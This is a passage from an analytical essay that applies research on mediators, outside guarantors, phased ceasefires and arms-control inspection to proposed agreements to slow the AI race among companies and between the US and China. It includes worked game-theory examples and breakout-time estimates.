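More surprisingly, Kydd argues that a neutral mediator has the same problem as Haig. In an invented example, a government holds 60 units of disputed land and doesn't know whether its opponent is determined or bluffing. Even a determined opponent would accept 20 units. If the government gives up nothing, a bluffing opponent will back down, but a determined one will go to war. The government expects such a war to leave it with 40 units of land and damage worth 20 units. It should therefore concede only if the opponent is at least 50% likely to be determined.

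Now suppose a mediator has learned that the chance of war is only 30% if the government keeps the land. If the mediator says so, the government will concede nothing. If the mediator says 70% and the government believes it, the government will give up the land and there will be no war. A neutral mediator who only wants peace will therefore say 70% whatever the truth is, so the government will ignore the warning. A mediator who shares the government's interests will be honest, because it also thinks that keeping the land is worth a 30% risk, so the government can believe this mediator when it says 70%.

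A mediator can be honest even if it cares less about the government's land than the government does. If it would also lose 20 in a war, it will be honest as long as it cares between 0.43 and 2.3 times as much as the government. If it cares more than that, it will advise against conceding even when the chance of war is 70%, so the government can't trust it.

The evidence is suggestive. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of mediated crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that the state that started the crisis did worse if it was allied to the mediator. This fits the idea that mediators persuade their friends to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers, and Kydd acknowledges that they may have used rewards and threats instead of advice. His reading of the Kosovo case is also disputed. Andrew Stigler has argued that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims by then and that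 the threat of invasion mattered little.

Kydd's argument covers only warnings about how determined the other side is, so a neutral mediator may still be the best choice for hosting talks or drafting terms. Economists have shown that, in theory, a neutral mediator with no power or information of its own can also make peace more likely. Each side tells the mediator in confidence how strong it is, and the mediator recommends terms under a rule that sometimes lets the talks fail, so that neither side gains by exaggerating. Kydd objects that a real mediator who had learned enough to prevent a war would not let it happen. AI developers could meet this objection by agreeing on the rule in advance and having software apply it, but they would still have to trust each other to keep the deal.

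### Why mediated agreements may not last

Mediators seem to help people reach agreements. Kydd quotes Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels are 39% more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own. *Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley 2008), a study of international crises from 1918 to 2001, found that mediation helps the sides settle in the short run but can leave them with a less durable agreement than they would have reached without it. The mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change, so their original reasons for signing disappear. Such comparisons are difficult because mediators often take on hard cases that might have ended badly anyway.

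Beardsley thinks the risk is greatest when a mediator relies on leverage. In 1993 foreign governments pressed Rwanda's government and the rebels to sign the Arusha Accords, and promised a peacekeeping force. The force was slow to deploy and weaker than expected. Extremist Hutu militias, which the peace process had deliberately excluded, used the opportunity to establish their dominance before the genocide of 1994. HD Centre's *It ain't over 'til it's over* notes a common complaint that mediators leave once they have a deal.

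A mediator with no leverage can sometimes do better. In 2005 Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, helped Indonesia and Aceh's separatist rebels write an agreement that turned the rebels into a legitimate political force. But the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already pushed both sides towards peace. Leverage may be the only way to stop a war when the sides aren't ready to make peace. NATO's bombing and Holbrooke's pressure ended the killing in Bosnia in 1995, although Beardsley still saw a real risk of renewed conflict there in 2013. He would therefore reserve leverage mainly for stopping mass bloodshed.

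For AI, the case for leverage depends on how long the commitment problem lasts. In the worked example, the leader needs a reason to hold back for only one year. Once the shift is over, the leader gets 4 from the deal and could get only 2 by racing, so the deal survives even if the mediator loses interest. If the leader's position kept getting worse, the mediator would have to stay involved as long as the decline continued.

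A mediator's leverage can also make it hard for one side to leave talks that the other is using to stall. A government might press a leading developer to keep negotiating while a follower uses the time to catch up.

### What Carter said and what he paid for

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent thirteen days at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. Sadat and Begin argued so badly that Carter soon kept them apart and carried an American draft between them. His team rewrote the draft more than twenty times.

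Egypt and Israel faced a commitment problem. Israel would give up land that it could recover only by war, in return for diplomatic recognition, which Egypt could withdraw in a day. The terms dealt with part of this problem. Israel withdrew in stages over about three years, and Egypt agreed to keep its army out of the strip of Sinai nearest to Israel and station only police there.

The United States paid for much of the rest. It promised to help Israel build two airbases to replace those it would lose in Sinai, and later guaranteed Israel's oil supply for fifteen years. After Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, Congress approved about $3 billion in aid for Israel and $1.8 billion for Egypt, mostly as loans. Carter also threatened Sadat when he prepared to leave the summit early, telling him that this would end Egypt's relationship with the United States.

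Beardsley's *The mediation dilemma*, which includes Carter's diplomacy among its cases, warns that mediators often leave a fragile peace. The peace between Egypt and Israel, however, has lasted for more than four decades. One likely reason is that the United States has given Egypt about $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since the 1980s, which Egypt would risk losing if it broke the treaty.

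A second agreement at Camp David promised self-government to the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza. It had no comparable money behind it, and nobody carried it out. Carter and Begin soon disagreed even about how long Begin had promised to stop building settlements. This agreement also differed from the first in that the Palestinians had no part in the talks and Begin was far more attached to the West Bank than to Sinai.

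Camp David also fits Kydd's theory, since the United States was Israel's closest ally and Israel was the side that gave up land. But the United States offered so much aid that nobody can tell how much Carter's advice persuaded Begin and how much the airbases did.

### Who could mediate between AI companies

Amodei's words cover two very different requests. To enable talks, the government would only have to grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, without joining the talks itself. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Whether or not they need a waiver, permission to talk would help companies exchange information and draft terms, but it would not stop them from breaking a promise later.

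A government that actually mediated could do more. It buys AI, controls chip exports and can propose laws, so it can offer rewards and threaten penalties that matter to every company. Chief executives could also cite pressure from Washington to shareholders who opposed a slowdown. Beardsley counts this kind of political cover among the benefits of leverage.

The Trump administration wants American companies to outpace China's. By Kydd's reasoning, this could make the administration more believable than a safety campaigner if it told those companies to slow down. But Kydd assumes that a mediator wants an agreement, and in September Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". The White House accord that Amodei described in November suggests that the administration's position has shifted somewhat since then. But Terry (2026) wrote on 1 December, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress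 to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The companies might also create their own mediator. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry body that would set common safety standards, possibly with checkpoints that models must pass as they become more powerful. Its staff would probably be good at drafting terms, but it would know only what its members chose to reveal and could offer them little except its approval. Other developers might suspect that its standards favoured the three founders. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) already calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The founders would also have reason to distrust the body, because an organisation set up to produce agreements would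 be tempted to tell each of them that the others were about to leave the talks.

METR knows more than such a body would, at least about Anthropic, but it cannot offer rewards, and its only threat is a bad report. Rivals may also suspect that METR wants a slowdown so much that it would exaggerate how well others are behaving. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which should reassure rivals a little, because a mediator that cared only about persuading them to slow down would have understated this.

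Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and supplies them with computing power they need. But it earns more when they buy more of it, which gives it a reason to prefer that they keep racing.

### Who could mediate between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments can already exchange messages directly. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, CNA's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that they would open a channel for discussing AI.

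The United States and China have little trust in each other. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from an account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Zartman notes that pressure sometimes strengthens a side's resistance instead of making it readier to negotiate. American limits on chip sales may be strengthening China's resistance in this way.

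No third party has an obvious claim to the job, but several have something to contribute.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it can offer | Whose side it seems to be on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Little about unreleased models | A venue and legitimacy | Neither |
| Singapore | Researchers and officials in both countries | A venue and draft terms | Neither: it has defence ties with the US and trades most with China |
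| Britain | American models, which a government institute tests | Technical expertise | The United States |
| Netherlands | The supply chain for advanced chips | Machines that chipmakers need | The United States: it already restricts sales to China |
| Unofficial dialogues between experts | How each side thinks | Advice | Each participant's own country |

The United Nations could not put much pressure on either government, because both can veto Security Council resolutions. Beardsley describes how Kofi Annan's attempt to arrange a ceasefire in Syria failed while Russia and China blocked any threat of punishment. Singapore has no power to punish anyone either, but it might find it easier to bring the two governments together. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both are seeking AI partners in Southeast Asia, so they may not want to turn down an invitation from the region.

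Britain would be in Haig's position. It knows a lot about American models because it is close to the United States, and that closeness gives Beijing a reason to doubt what Britain says about them.

By Kydd's reasoning, unofficial dialogues may be the most useful for carrying warnings. His ideal mediator is on your side but knows the other side well, and such people are rare. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman's *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on seven years of unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese about AI and national security. If an American participant tells Washington that Beijing will refuse a certain limit, officials can't easily dismiss this as a Chinese bargaining tactic. A Chinese participant could carry similar warnings to Beijing.

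Nobody on this list could afford to compensate the United States or China for giving up a lead in AI, as Washington compensated Israel for Sinai. The two would have to compensate each other, perhaps with chip exports, lower tariffs or concessions in other disputes. Thorbecke wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest, so that existential risks aren't used as leverage. That would help the two countries keep warning each other about incidents during a trade dispute, but it would also rule out the most obvious ways for either to compensate the other for restraint.

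## Outside guarantees and ceasefires that last

Governments and rebels often agree on how to share power after a civil war and then go back to fighting. Between 1950 and 2004, violence resumed after 32% of peace agreements and 38% of ceasefires, according to the researcher Andrew Mack. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, blames the need to merge the two sides' armies after signing. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their troops, so a betrayal leaves them roughly where they were. Rebels who have handed in their weapons can neither defend themselves nor punish a government that breaks its word. Both sides foresee this danger, so they refuse to sign, or they sign and stop disarming at the first suspicious incident. Walter's remedy is a guarantor, a third party that promises to protect the sides or punish a breach after they have signed.

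### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

Walter tested this on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides held serious peace talks in 17 of them, and drafted at least a ceasefire in all but one of those 17. Only eight wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years.

| | Wars | Settlements that lasted five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, with an outside guarantor | 6 | 6 |
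| Talks, without a guarantor | 11 | 2 |
| No serious talks | 24 | 0 |

Walter compares the six successes with a guarantor to two successes in the 35 wars without one. That exaggerates the difference, because in 24 of the 35 nobody was seriously negotiating and there was nothing to guarantee. Without those 24, the gap is still large: all six wars with a guarantor were successes, compared with two of the eleven without one. Having a mediator was only weakly related to the outcome.

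The two exceptions, Colombia and Yemen, fit her explanation. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants did most of the fighting, and in Yemen, the royalists had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each large operation. Neither side had a loyal army to give up or to use in a surprise attack on the other.

In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the 1979 settlement required Robert Mugabe's guerrillas to gather at assembly points, where the Rhodesian army could have attacked them. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, which Mugabe later called "really vital". The force was too small to win a war, but the Rhodesians could not have attacked the camps without risking war with Britain. In Sudan in 1972, a personal promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, was enough for the southern rebels, who depended less on outsiders because the agreement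 gave them a regional government and half the places in the army's southern command.

In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied this kind of power-sharing in 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They found that peace was more likely to last when the settlement divided more kinds of power: political, territorial, military and economic. Walter doubts that power-sharing is enough by itself. Nigeria's government offered the Ibo rebels an amnesty, federal jobs and mostly Ibo police in their own areas, but the rebels still feared a massacre. Walter concludes in her later book, *Committing to Peace*, that a settlement needs both power-sharing and an outside guarantee while the armies disarm.

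Six cases is a small sample, and outside powers may choose to guarantee the settlements that look most likely to hold. Walter also admits that when a foreign power sends more than 10,000 troops, it is hard to tell a settlement from an imposed peace. She counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success, but Syria sent about 30,000 troops there, and most historians date the end of that civil war to 1990.

### What helps ceasefires between states

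States keep their armies after a ceasefire, so the problem is milder for them, but some still go back to war. Virginia Page Fortna studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states that ended from 1946 to 1997. In *Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2003), she found that peace lasted longer when there were demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit third-party guarantees, and joint commissions in which the former enemies settle disputes themselves.

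*Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) reviews her results in detail. Peace almost always lasted when the agreement kept troops at least 2 km apart, but it broke down in every case with only a partial demilitarized zone. After their 1965 war, Indian and Pakistani soldiers stood less than 30 yards apart in some places. Peace held better under precise agreements than under vague ones. The risk of another war was higher where negotiations continued under an outside mediator and lower where there were joint commissions. Other research finds that ceasefires with outside monitors are more likely to hold if someone acts on the monitors' reports.

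In an article for the website Good Authority, Fortna writes that peacekeeping can cut the risk of another war by 80%. If two states would otherwise have a 10% chance of fighting again each year, a cut of that size would lower that chance to 2%. The chance of another war within ten years would fall from 65% to 18%.

These comparisons could mislead, because states choose what to sign. If only states that already wanted peace accepted strong agreements, the agreements would look effective even if they did nothing. Fortna controlled for other influences on peace, including how decisively the war ended, how much it cost, the balance of power and the two states' earlier conflicts. She also checked which wars produced strong agreements. According to her book *Peace Time*, states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is hardest to achieve. That would make strong agreements look less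 useful than they are, just as a drug can look useless if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients.

No statistical control can capture what leaders privately intended, however. A larger study also partly contradicts Fortna's findings. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), whose work Charap and colleagues describe, examined 188 ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that an agreement's overall strength made no difference to how long peace lasted, although on-site verification and aerial surveillance did. The evidence on peacekeepers is more consistent. Walter once found little sign that they lengthen peace, as Caplan (2017) notes in *Why Peace endures*, but in 2021 she, Fortna and Lise Morjé Howard reviewed the research on civil wars and judged the effect strong.

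### Peace under pressure

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, used Fortna's set of wars and found that ceasefires tend to collapse when outsiders have pushed the two sides into them. Such a ceasefire reflects what the outsiders wanted, and at least one side may think it could have won more by fighting on. Once the outsiders lose interest, that side has a reason to resume fighting, however well the negotiators drafted the agreement. Outsiders do better when they help keep a peace that the two sides have already chosen.

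For example, Israel withdrew from Sinai after the 1956 Suez war, under heavy American pressure, and United Nations peacekeepers took up positions on the Egyptian side of the border. In May 1967 Egypt told them to leave, and they did. Egypt and Israel were at war again within three weeks.

The kind of pressure also seems to matter. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020) compared similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no lasting effect. Unlike issuing statements alone, sending soldiers shows that a government cares about the result.

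A guarantor therefore has to be willing to stay. In the worked example of the leader and the follower, the one-year deal fails because the follower could get 6 next year by locking in. Suppose a guarantor threatens to punish the follower for locking in. If the follower expects to lose about 1.56 from the punishment, it will settle for about 4.44 next year. The leader can then get 10 − 0.9 × 4.44, or about 6, which is enough to make it wait. If the follower would lose 3 from the full punishment, it must think the guarantor is at least 52% likely to carry it out. If the threat ever lapses, the follower can demand 0.6 of the prize, and the leader can no longer do better by racing.

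### Promises to Belgium and Ukraine

Guarantors, like mediators, have commitment problems. Walter gives three conditions for a guarantor's promise to be credible. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, be strong enough to punish either side, and show its resolve beforehand, for instance by placing troops where an attacker would have to fight them.

Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and the peace held for 75 years. Then Germany, which had inherited Prussia's promise, invaded. Britain went to war, since it had its own reasons to keep Germany away from the Channel. But Britain had no troops in Belgium, and Germany's chancellor was dismayed that it would fight over what he called "a scrap of paper".

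The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 offered a weaker guarantee. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads left over from the Soviet Union, although Russia controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. They had to go to the UN Security Council if somebody attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and otherwise only had to consult. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

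The memorandum met none of Walter's conditions. The United States and Britain most wanted the warheads removed, and they had that by 1996. They were not prepared to fight a nuclear power for Ukraine and had no troops there. The third signatory, Russia, was the country Ukraine most needed protection from, and it had a veto in the Security Council. An AI developer that handed over its model weights in return for promises would be in Ukraine's position.

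The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, meant to end the fighting in eastern Ukraine, failed for other reasons. Charap and colleagues found that the terms were ambiguous, the monitors had no mandate to say who had broken them, and violators faced no penalty. Soldatenko's *In the Shadow of the Minsk Agreements* (2025) argues that Ukraine would need security guarantees before it could commit to another ceasefire. Ukraine's main fear is the one Walter describes. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Russia could use a pause to rebuild its army while insisting on limits to Ukraine's.

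The Trump administration made several peace proposals during 2025, but a year later the US security guarantee for Ukraine was still unsettled. On 19 November 2026 Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and one of his negotiators, said that Russia had accepted a guarantee modelled on Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. Congress and Russia would both have to approve the guarantee, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua (*The US Has Proposed a Complex Process for Approving Security Guarantees for Ukraine*, 2026). Trump would also have to decide that it served American interests and was unlikely to be triggered. The next day Trump declined to describe the guarantee until there was a peace deal (Kostenko, *Trump Refuses to Name US Security Guarantees for Ukraine before a Peace Deal*, 2026). Kyiv had not yet seen a written commitment (Zoria, *Washington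 now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, 2026).

A vote in Congress would make the promise more believable, because a later president would find it harder to drop. The other conditions weaken the promise. If Washington offers protection only when it thinks an attack is improbable anyway, Ukraine will get that protection when it needs it least, though "unlikely to be triggered" could also describe a guarantee strong enough to deter every attack. Ukraine would also have to agree to peace before learning what protection it would get.

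On 30 November President Zelensky said he had discussed specific options for guarantees with the head of US European Command for the first time (Curran, 2026, *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate*). On 2 December American and European officials were still working on ideas to show Moscow (Vivdych, 2026, *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow*). UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) reports that Washington has been urging Kyiv to settle by 3 January, when Democrats take control of Congress, because it fears that the new Congress will increase support for Ukraine. A peace that Ukraine accepted only to meet that deadline would be the kind that Werner and Yuen expect to fail.

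### When a developer is exposed

A developer that slows down keeps its chips, engineers and models, so it is more like a state under a ceasefire than a rebel group that has disarmed. But it can lose time. Suppose an agreement halves the rate of progress and one developer secretly continues at full speed. If the others take four months to notice and two more to return to full speed, the cheat gains about three months of normal progress on them. That would erase a two-month lead but not a one-year lead. If three months were enough to build a system that rapidly improves itself, even a year's lead might not help.

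Developers would be far more vulnerable if slowing down meant selling their chips, cancelling orders for new ones or dismissing their researchers. They could then no longer respond quickly if another developer broke the agreement, and Walter's argument would apply in full. An agreement should therefore let each developer keep the means to start again, although those means also make cheating easier.

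Armies deal with the same difficulty by moving apart. Both keep their weapons, but neither can attack without crossing open ground in view of the other. The equivalent in AI is a long breakout time, the time a party that abandons a limit needs to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. In the example above, it would have to be well over six months to give the others time to notice and respond. Developers could lengthen it by setting the limit far below the level they fear, or by disconnecting some of the fast links that let thousands of chips train one model together. They could still use those chips to serve customers.

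The margin would also need to grow as AI improves. Charap and colleagues think that a demilitarised zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than earlier ones because weapons have advanced. Similarly, if AI systems doubled the speed of research, a breakout time of one year would shrink to about six months without anyone breaking the agreement.

### Slowing down in stages

Enemies who don't trust each other often divide a ceasefire into phases. Each side gives up a little and continues only if the other does the same, so if one side cheats, the other has lost only what it gave up in that step. Fortna explains this reasoning in an article on the ceasefire that Israel and Hamas agreed in January 2025. She expected the danger to be greatest at the start and again after six weeks, when the first phase would end and the two sides would need an agreement on the second. They failed to reach one,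 and Israel resumed large-scale attacks in March.

AI developers could take computing power out of training in the same way. Suppose the leader uses 100 units and the follower 60. If each withdraws 10% of what it has left every three months, the leader keeps the same relative advantage, and either can stop as soon as the other misses a step. If each withdrew 10 units at a time instead, they would have 60 and 20 after four steps, and the leader would have 3 times as much as the follower, up from about 1.7 times. Developers could avoid the gap that ended the ceasefire in Gaza by agreeing on every step at the outset and having each one take effect automatically unless somebody proves a breach.

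Walter thinks disarming in stages only postpones the problem in a civil war. However slowly the two sides disarm, they eventually reach a point where one of them can't defend itself, and each knows the other can wait for that moment. AI developers who only want to slow down don't have to go that far. They can stop withdrawing computing power while each still has enough to respond if another cheats. This seems to me the best reason to think staged limits would work better for them than for rebels. That reason would not hold if one small step could decide the contest, as the loss of a mountain pass can in a war.

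A joint commission could help with smaller disputes. For example, developers will disagree about whether retraining an old model counts as training a new one, and engineers from each company could settle such questions before anyone retaliates.

Companies could also copy power-sharing by owning shares in each other. A leader with shares in the follower would gain something if the follower overtook it. In the worked example, the best one-year deal is worth 4.6 to the leader and 5.4 to the follower, while if the leader locks in, it gets 6 and the follower gets 2. If the leader receives the shares on signing and can keep them even if it races, it needs a stake of about 41% before waiting is the better choice. A stake of about 26% would make up its shortfall of 1.4 only if it lost the shares by racing. Competition authorities would probably object to a 41% holding.

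### Who would punish a breach

For an agreement among American companies, the federal government is the only obvious guarantor with enough power, though Congress would first have to give it that duty. Chip makers and cloud providers could also seriously damage a company by cutting off its supply. But, like Microsoft, they profit from the race, so they fail Walter's first condition.

Instead of relying on a guarantor, each company could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the agreement. In the worked example, the follower has to expect a loss of 1.56 out of a total prize of 10, so its deposit would have to be worth nearly a sixth of everything the companies are competing for. If they are right about how valuable advanced AI will be, none of them has that much money. Smaller deposits might still discourage minor breaches.

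No outside power could punish both the United States and China. The Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that AI developers depend on, so they could penalize China for a breach. They are much less likely to act against the United States, because both rely on it for defence. China would have little reason to trust a guarantee enforced only against China. The two governments would have to punish each other's breaches, for example by holding back chips or rare earths. A staged agreement would therefore suit them better than one that required a large concession at the start.

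## Hidden cheating and inspection

Neither the United States nor China can punish a breach that it hasn't noticed. This matters more when a shift in power comes from a decision, such as building a nuclear weapon, than when it happens without any government planning it, as when one economy outgrows another. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that such decisions cause nearly all the shifts large and fast enough to risk a war. They conclude that the danger comes from being unable to see what the other side has decided.

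### When growing stronger is a choice

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates its argument with the 1980s. Japan's and West Germany's economies were growing fast compared with America's, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and Washington never saw them as threats. Iran's economy was, if anything, falling behind America's, but a bomb would have protected Iran from an American invasion.

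A bomb takes years to build, so a stronger rival that sees the work begin can attack before it is finished. A state that expects this won't begin. Smaller projects can go ahead because they aren't worth a war. So if both sides can see everything, the kind of build-up that would cause a preventive war never starts.

A variant of the worked example of the leader and the follower shows this. Suppose the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.3 unless it uses 0.5 on a project that raises that chance to 0.7 next year. Without the project, the two divide the prize according to their odds, which is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the follower. If the follower finishes the project, it can insist on 0.6 of the prize from next year on. The leader's share is then worth 4.3, and the follower's is worth 5.2 after subtracting the 0.5 used on the project. Locking in now is still worth 6 to the leader and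 2 to the follower.

A leader that can watch the follower will lock in as soon as the project starts, because locking in gets it 6 rather than 4.3. The follower would then get 1.5 instead of 3, so it doesn't start the project, and the deal holds.

A leader that can't watch the follower has no good policy, because the follower will start the project if the leader always trusts it, and a leader that always races will race against followers that kept their word. In the only equilibrium, the follower starts the project 37% of the time and the leader races 81% of the time. In 63% of those races, the follower has done nothing wrong. The leader's expected payoff is 6 and the follower's is about 2.2, so both are worse off than if the leader could watch.

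Inspectors could prevent this without being perfect. If they catch the project in time with probability r, the follower's expected payoff from starting it is 5.2 − 3.7r. When r is above about 0.6, that is less than the 3 it gets from complying with the agreement.

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear programme. The political scientist David Lake objected that there was little uncertainty in Washington, because nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. But officials could be so sure of something false only because they could not see what Iraq was doing.

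Some of an AI developer's power comes from investments that are easy to see, such as a large data centre, which takes many months to build and uses as much electricity as a town. Better training methods are much harder to see, because a small team can develop one on computers the company already owns. Debs and Monteiro's argument is therefore more reassuring about investment in chips than about training methods.

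Embedded evaluators have a larger role when a follower chooses whether to catch up than they would if shifts in power simply happened. Their reports could still alarm the leader, but a follower that knows a report is coming may not try to catch up.

### Why states turn inspectors away

Inspection is useful, but states don't often agree to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains that an inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it helps an enemy defeat that state. Often no inspection can do both. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These three contests account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries.

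Iraq had good reason to worry about inspectors. In the 1990s the United States used the UN's inspection mission to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed those services, among other targets.

In the example, the leader will accept a deal worth 7 as long as its chance of winning by locking in is no higher than 0.8. Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating by the follower at least 60% of the time without revealing enough to raise the leader's chance from 0.7 to above 0.8. If they reveal more, the follower has to give up a larger share of the prize to keep the leader from locking in, and it may do better to refuse the inspectors.

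Among AI developers, the leader may have more to fear from inspection than the follower does. The leader's most valuable secrets are its methods, and a rival that learned them could catch up faster. Inspection could then cause the shift in power the leader feared. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for this reason.

### Four arms agreements

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Cheating | How it ended |
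|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers; size of cruisers | Declarations, naval attachés and spies | Several overweight cruisers | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections; complaints to the UN Security Council | A huge secret Soviet programme | Still in force |
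| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | A Russian cruise missile, according to the United States | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Uranium enrichment and stockpiles | Continuous monitoring by international inspectors | Minor overruns while all parties remained in the deal | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 |

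The naval treaty worked without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. A ship's exact weight was harder to judge. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered she was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Such violations mattered less than the treaty's failure to limit the number of cruisers as well as their size. The navies competed to build cruisers until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too.

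Laboratories are much easier to hide than battleships, and the ones that make vaccines can also make weapons. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the weapons programme until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

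The lack of inspections also made it hard for the United States to prove its innocence. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a similar programme until he toured their old facilities in 1991. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. American officials said that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and the country's defences against biological attack. These objections match almost exactly the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe.

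The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so inspectors didn't have to count them; a single one was a violation. But the Soviet Union still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived outside the factory in Votkinsk and X-rayed part of the canisters that came out. The images showed enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the whole design.

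The inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were due to be destroyed. American officials say that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. They say Russia disguised the missile by testing it at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one, since either test could have been legal by itself. The United States first accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and made accusations of its own.

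The Iran deal had the most intrusive inspections of the four. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored everything from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops and repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump left the deal anyway, partly because many of the limits would expire and because it did not cover Iran's missiles.

Inspection did well in these four cases at exposing or preventing hidden cheating, but it couldn't keep a government in an agreement it no longer wanted. How long an agreement lasts is a poor measure of success, since the agreement with the worst cheating is the only one still in force. Four cases can't prove much, especially since states tend to accept strict inspections where they have least to hide.

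### How long a cheat would need

The Iran deal's negotiators based many of its limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, it was two or three months. The negotiators wanted it to be at least a year, so that other governments would have time to discover the attempt and respond.

A similar calculation for AI starts with how much ground a cheat can gain in secret:

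ground gained = (secret pace − permitted pace) × (months to detect + months to respond)

The agreement is safe if this gain, added to any lead that the cheat already had, is smaller than a decisive lead.

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the earlier rate, though possibly 1.3 or 3 times, which gives a rough idea of the current pace. Suppose an agreement returns every developer to the earlier rate, but one secretly continues at its current rate. Suppose also that a 12-month lead would be decisive and that the leader is 5 months ahead, with leads measured in months of progress at the permitted rate. The leader would then need to gain 7 more months by cheating, and the follower would need to gain 17.

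| Secret pace (permitted pace = 1) | Time a cheating leader needs | Time a cheating follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23 months | 57 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 17 months |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 8.5 months |

If the others need four months to notice and two to respond, the agreement survives a cheating leader at a pace of 2, but not at 3. It survives a cheating follower in every row. The leader is the more dangerous cheat here because it has less far to go, whereas the theory of preventive war is mostly about what the rising side will do later. Still, at a pace of 2, a cheating follower would erase the leader's advantage in five months.

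Nobody knows whether a decisive lead is 3 months, 12 months or 3 years. That depends mainly on how much AI can speed up its own development.

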